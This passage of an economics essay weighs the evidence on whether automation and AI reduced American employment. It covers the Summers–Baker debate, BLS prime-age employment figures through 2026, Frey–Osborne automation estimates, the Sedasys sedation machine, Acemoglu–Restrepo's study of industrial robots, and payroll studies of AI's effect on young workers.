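Aneesh Chopra, a former chief technology officer at the White House, was the fourth speaker in that discussion, according to The Hamilton Project's *The future of work in the age of the machine* (2015). When Chopra recommended education policies, Summers called the idea that training would solve the problem an "evasion". Summers argued that training might help one person get a job, but someone else would then miss out unless employers wanted more workers overall. He saw no sign of a skills shortage. Wages were rising by 2% a year, no faster than five years before, and he could not find even a small part of the economy where employers were bidding up pay to attract scarce workers.

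Summers thought that weak demand was limiting what he called the "finite number of jobs," and that governments could raise that number by getting people and businesses to spend more. He was not claiming that the number was permanently fixed, which is the fallacy Andreessen complained about. His argument undermines the second half of Miller's thesis, that slow growth in skills kept workers from benefiting from new machines. Skills may still determine who gets a job, even if they have little effect on the number of jobs.

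Mike Konczal of the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal think tank, wrote that Summers had "demolished" the case against robots. When a journalist then asked Summers what he had meant, Summers said in The Washington Post's *Robots are hurting middle class workers and education won't solve the problem* (2015) that technology had probably been an important cause of inequality, but not the only one and perhaps not the largest. He thought the country was in the early stages of a wave of labor-replacing innovation. He gave the example of his economics department, which had one assistant for every two professors when he began teaching. Voice mail, word processing and email had since cut this to a couple of assistants for a couple of dozen professors.

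He also defended education as an investment that raises productivity and incomes. But he didn't expect it to reduce inequality much, because almost two-thirds of the people who would be in the labor force in 2030 had already left school, and most inequality was between people with similar education. He preferred more progressive taxes, an economy in which employers had to compete for workers, and stronger bargaining power for those workers.

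Konczal's response, *What are the Robots Doing?* (Roosevelt Institute, 2015), separated three claims: that technology had contributed to 35 years of stagnant wages and falling participation in work, that it explained the weak recovery after the 2007–2009 recession, and that it would eventually make most human work unnecessary. Summers had rejected only the claim about the recovery. This reading fits his 2017 interview with Axios, *Summers*, in which he called technology's effect on the demand for labor one of the defining trends of the past 40 years.

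His productivity argument counts somewhat against this longer claim too, since productivity also grew by only about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994. But replacing workers gradually over 40 years would add much less to productivity in any one year than replacing them suddenly after 2000, so the effect would be easier to miss.

### What still divided the two sides

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later considered why AI had not raised productivity, in a paper whose abstract DeLong (2017) reprinted in *Should-Read*. The hopes might be false, the statistics might have missed the gains, a few people might have captured them, or the full effects might take time. They thought delay was probably the biggest reason, because businesses must first develop and adopt other innovations that make the technology useful.

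A delay before new technology raises productivity may explain why productivity grew slowly, but it makes technology harder to blame for jobs that had already gone. Summers had raised this objection at the forum with the example of a shop that replaces its cashiers. The shop would keep them until the new system worked and would meanwhile need extra people to install it, so a long delay should temporarily increase jobs. Errors in the statistics don't do much to strengthen the case against technology either. Official figures may well miss improvements in the quality of a phone or a free website, but they can record a shop that sells the same goods with fewer hours of work.

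Slow productivity growth is good evidence that machines had not eliminated many jobs since 2000, but much weaker evidence that they had not held down pay. In the worked example, raising λ from 1 to 2 cut the wage by 29% but raised output per worker by only 6%, because everyone kept working. Over ten years, that is about 0.6% a year, which a slowdown elsewhere in the economy could hide. If a fifth of the workers then left, total output would fall to 1% below its starting level, but output per remaining worker would be 24% higher than at the start, or more than 2% a year over a decade. The exact figures depend on the choice of F.

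Baker instead blamed the trade deficit and weak demand after the housing crash. The crash explains the sudden fall in employment after 2007 far better than technology does. But it cannot explain why men had been leaving work since the 1960s, or what Autor, speaking to MIT Technology Review, called the "great sag" that began in 2000, although imports may have contributed to the sag. If Baker was right, a stronger economy should bring most of the missing workers back, while Summers expected the share of men without work to stay high even after a full recovery.

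Summers told The Washington Post that he would expect labor-replacing technology to reduce pay, employment or both. Which one falls depends partly on what people can live on if they stop working, and on whether a minimum wage keeps employers from cutting pay. Miller's main figures counted people without jobs, so they would not include a bookkeeper who lost her position to software and now cleans hotel rooms for less money.

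## What happened to the jobs and the machines

The share of prime-age Americans who were not working fell in the years after Miller's article. Her figures match the 2014 averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population by age, sex, and race*, and by 2019 the bureau was reporting much lower ones.

| Period | Prime-age men not working | Prime-age women not working |
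|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16.4% | 30.0% |
| 2019 | 13.6% | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 13.7% | about 25% |
| March 2026 | 13.8% | 24.6% |

From 2014 to 2019, the number of prime-age people with jobs grew by 5.5 million, while the prime-age population grew by only 1.8 million. If machines had been the main reason for the missing jobs, employers would probably not have employed so many more people while the machines were improving. Dean Baker's explanation, weak demand, fits the recovery much better. His colleagues took the same view in CEPR's *Employment-to-Population Ratio of Prime-Age (25-54) Men, 1996-2015* (2015), when the employed share of prime-age men was still almost three percentage points below its level before the recession. Technology may still have held employment down somewhat.

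The recovery was much more complete for women. By March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of women out of work was slightly below the 25% Miller gave for the late 1990s, so the increase she reported had disappeared. The share of men out of work had fallen by only about a quarter of its rise since the late 1960s, so a strong economy did not undo most of whatever had kept them from working.

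### Summers's forecast

In his 2013 lecture, Summers predicted that between one in seven and one in six prime-age men (14.3% to 16.7%) would be out of work a decade later. *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, puts the employed share of these men at 86.3% in 2023. That leaves 13.7% out of work, so Summers was slightly too pessimistic. The share was about 17% when he spoke, so he had predicted a partial recovery, and the actual recovery went a little further.

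This near miss supports Summers's extrapolation more than his explanation. He extended a decades-long trend and would have reached the same number whether machines, imports or disability benefits had caused it. The trend may have since stopped. The share of prime-age men without work was about 11% in 2000, 12.5% in 2007 and 13.6% in 2019, all years near the end of an expansion. It jumped to about 18% during the pandemic in 2020, but was back near its 2019 level by 2023 and was still there in March 2026.

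### The occupations Miller named

Miller named telemarketers as the most endangered occupation and recreational therapists as the least. She took both from *The Future of Employment* (2013), a paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. Recreational therapists use activities such as sports and art to treat people who are ill or disabled.

Frey and Osborne began with a Labor Department database that describes what each occupation requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they decided whether computers could do all of the work in each of 70 occupations if enough data were available. They then scored every occupation on nine things they expected to be hard for machines, including originality, persuasion, caring for others, dexterity and working in cramped spaces. They fitted a statistical model to the scores and decisions for the 70 occupations, then used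 it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The probability was 99% for telemarketers and 0.28% for recreational therapists. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%.

The model therefore extrapolated from the researchers' opinions about 70 occupations to 702, without any data on jobs that machines had taken. Its probabilities describe what is technically possible, and Frey and Osborne gave only a loose date of "perhaps a decade or two". They also did not allow for differences between people with the same job title. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn did so in a 2016 paper for the OECD, using workers' descriptions of their tasks in the OECD's skills survey. They put only 9% of American jobs at high risk, because most people in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk also did things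 that were hard to automate.

Telemarketing jobs did collapse, from roughly 235,000 in 2014 to around 80,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys of employers. Machines took over some of the work through automatic dialing, but call centers abroad and people no longer answering unknown numbers also reduced the need for telemarketers. The number of recreational therapists fell too, from about 18,000 to about 16,000, although their work is very hard to automate. Such jobs can still decline if hospitals and nursing homes do not pay for more of them.

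Miller also reported that the government expected the numbers of pilots and advertising sales agents to decline over the next decade, though its projections for 2012 to 2022 showed only small declines. The number of advertising sales agents fell much further, from about 155,000 to around 110,000, as advertisers moved to Google and Facebook, where software sells most of the space in automatic auctions. The number of pilots rose from about 104,000 to around 150,000. Autopilots had been flying planes for most of each trip for decades, but airlines still had to put two pilots in the cockpit, and people flew more. The share of a pilot's tasks that a machine could do was a poor guide to employment because neither the staffing rules nor the demand for flights depended on it.

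### The sedation machine

The machine at the Seattle hospital was Sedasys, which Johnson & Johnson designed for colonoscopies and similar examinations. It gave patients the sedative propofol while monitoring their breathing and oxygen, and regularly prompted them to squeeze a handset. If a patient did not respond or was low on oxygen, Sedasys reduced or stopped the drug. The Food and Drug Administration rejected it in 2010 and approved it in 2013 for healthy adults only.

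Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in March 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had campaigned against the machine, which was approved only on the condition that someone trained in anesthesia be immediately available. Miller had mentioned this standby arrangement as a sign that people would keep a role. The Washington Post had reported a cost of about $150 per procedure, against as much as $2,000 for an anesthesiologist, but a hospital saves much less if it still has to keep an anesthesiologist nearby.

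The design was also a problem. Basavana Goudra and Preet Mohinder Singh argued in *Failure of Sedasys: Destiny or Poor Design?* (2017) that the machine's sedation was lighter than doctors and patients had come to expect. Sedasys ended because of poor sales, not because it was unsafe, and professional resistance and the machine's limits probably both contributed to those poor sales.

Radiologists are a useful comparison because machines did succeed in their field. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since computers would read scans better within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that more than 500 AI imaging products now have regulatory clearance, and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against a patient's history, decide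 what is urgent and take responsibility for the report. An aging population also needs more scans. Autor expected this result when a machine takes over one task in a job whose other tasks still need a person.

### Robots in factories

The best evidence that machines reduced employment came from factory robots, most of which did not learn. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University studied industrial robots, which weld, paint and package goods without a human operator. The day after their working paper came out, Miller (2017) covered it in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs*.

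Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the country into commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. They knew how many robots each industry had installed but not where, so they estimated each zone's exposure from the industries it had specialized in before the robots arrived. A zone full of car factories was therefore much more exposed than one full of insurance offices. They then compared changes in employment and wages across zones between 1990 and 2007.

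A struggling American industry might cut workers and buy robots at the same time, which would make it look as if the robots had caused the job losses. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how quickly each industry had adopted robots in Europe, where purchases would reflect improvements in the technology more than American firms' troubles. They also controlled for imports, offshoring and the make-up of each zone's workforce.

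In the working paper, one more robot for every thousand workers eliminated 6.2 jobs per thousand in an isolated area and lowered wages there by 0.7%. The national estimates were three jobs and 0.25%. In the final version, which the Journal of Political Economy published in 2020, the national effect on jobs was similar, but the drop in wages was larger, at 0.42%. The estimated total loss was about 400,000 jobs, well below the upper estimate of 670,000 that Miller reported in 2017.

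The local and national figures differ because areas trade with each other. Suppose a robot eliminates four jobs in Detroit, but cheaper cars leave buyers in Denver with more money to spend, which creates two jobs there. A researcher who compares the two cities sees a gap of six jobs, although the country has lost only two. Detroit's loss also includes the jobs of shop assistants whose customers no longer have factory wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect from the local one, so the national estimate is less certain.

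Even the larger estimate is small compared with the decline that worried Miller in 2014. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, which lowered the employed share of the population by about 0.2 percentage points, according to the published estimate. Total employment grew by more than 25 million between 1990 and 2007. But the losses from robots were concentrated in places like Detroit and were up to twice as large for men as for women, so robots may partly explain why men's employment recovered less.

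In 2014 Miller emphasized machines that were entering hospitals, hotels and newsrooms. *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation* (Miller, 2016) instead used factory workers as its main examples and focused on machines that made a fixed process cheaper. Steelmakers, for instance, shed 75% of their workforce between 1962 and 2005 while shipping as much steel as before, largely because of a more efficient kind of mill. Miller also cited a Ball State University analysis that attributed only about 13% of lost manufacturing jobs to trade and the rest to productivity. That figure is doubtful because, as the economist Susan Houseman later pointed out, much of the measured productivity growth came from computers becoming more powerful, which the statistics count as extra output even if no machine has replaced a worker.

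In Miller's 2017 article, Restrepo also suggested that technology might be creating jobs outside the places that were losing them. A laid-off worker in Detroit might then need to move as well as retrain.

### AI and young workers

Chatbots revived the worry about learning machines, and this time researchers could test it with payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, divided them into five groups, and tracked employment by age. This evidence is much better than Erik Brynjolfsson's earlier chart of productivity and employment, which had been very weak evidence in 2014.

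Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%. In less exposed occupations, such as nursing aide, young workers did about as well as older ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers at the same firm in the same month, in case the firms employing many young programmers had simply had a bad few years. This comparison removes any change shared across a firm, such as a software company cutting back on both receptionists and programmers because interest rates rose. They still found a 16% fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. For older age groups, the estimates were much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern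 held when the researchers left out technology firms, computer occupations and jobs that people can do remotely. It appeared only in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks. Young people's employment grew in occupations where people used AI mostly to assist with their work.

The comparison within firms cannot remove every other influence. When borrowing becomes expensive, a company may cancel its graduate programming scheme but keep its senior programmers and receptionists, which would look just like an effect of AI. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the decline began in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few firms had reorganized around it. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were already cutting back. Firms that use ADP are not a random sample of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that other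 factors may have contributed.

National surveys show less change. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in earlier periods of new technology. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 66.0% of Americans aged 20 to 24 had jobs in March 2026, compared with averages of 67.3% in 2019 and 62.9% in 2014. So if AI is keeping beginners out of programming and customer service, most of them seem to be finding other work. They may be earning less, but these figures don't measure pay.

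Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offers mixed evidence on whether AI is putting people out of work. In August 2025 its economists Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan found that unemployment had risen more since 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, with a correlation of 0.47. This suggests that AI may have contributed, but the correlation could also reflect a slump in technology hiring. Surveys that the bank helped to run found that workers using AI saved an average of 5.4% of their hours, or about 1.4% of hours across all workers, including those who did not use it. Savings on that scale would not by themselves lead firms to dismiss many people. Potts (2026) reported in *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that the bank's work on AI adoption did not yet match the industry's claims.

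### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported the estimate in *1m+ missing jobs*. The estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. Actual white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which is unusual outside a recession, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the 1.5 million gap to people firms never hired and named AI as one possible cause.

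This would explain why companies attribute so few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs a month in the US. Company announcements are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because an executive may prefer to blame AI for cuts that followed weak sales, and a firm that stops recruiting graduates makes no announcement.

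Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, compared with an average of 6.2% in 2014. Gould pointed out in *A weakening labor market*, for the Economic Policy Institute, that the fall from 4.1% in October was not good news because it came from people leaving the labor force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That one-month loss proves little, because the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change is about 122,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

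Economists disagreed about what the November report meant. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought hiring had stalled because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. If so, firms should have been raising pay to compete for workers, but hourly wages had grown by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, but this isn't what mass replacement by machines would look like either. In February, Scheid (2026), in *'Prime-age' Americans in workforce rise to 25-year high as jobs picture darkens*, had reported that the share of prime-age people working or looking for work was at its highest in nearly 25 years.

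### From bookkeepers to beginners

By 2014, computers had most reduced routine jobs near the middle of the pay range, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and factory production. The signs of trouble are now in software, customer service, marketing and graphic design. Customer service overlaps with the older group, but people had expected computers to make programming and design jobs more valuable. Manufacturing, meanwhile, gained 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, partly because of investment in AI. Health care has also kept growing.

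The people at risk have changed too. In 2005 a bookkeeper with 20 years of experience could still lose her job to software, but experience now seems to protect programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace "book-learning" more easily than what people learn on the job, which would leave new graduates with the least to offer. This fits Polanyi's paradox, since textbooks contain the part of a job that people have managed to write down. But college graduates as a group are still doing well. In October 2026 unemployment was 2.6% among those aged 25 and over, compared with 3.8% for people who had only finished high school.

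Experience protected people less in occupations that employ few college graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in these occupations, employment in the more exposed jobs had fallen behind for workers up to age 40.
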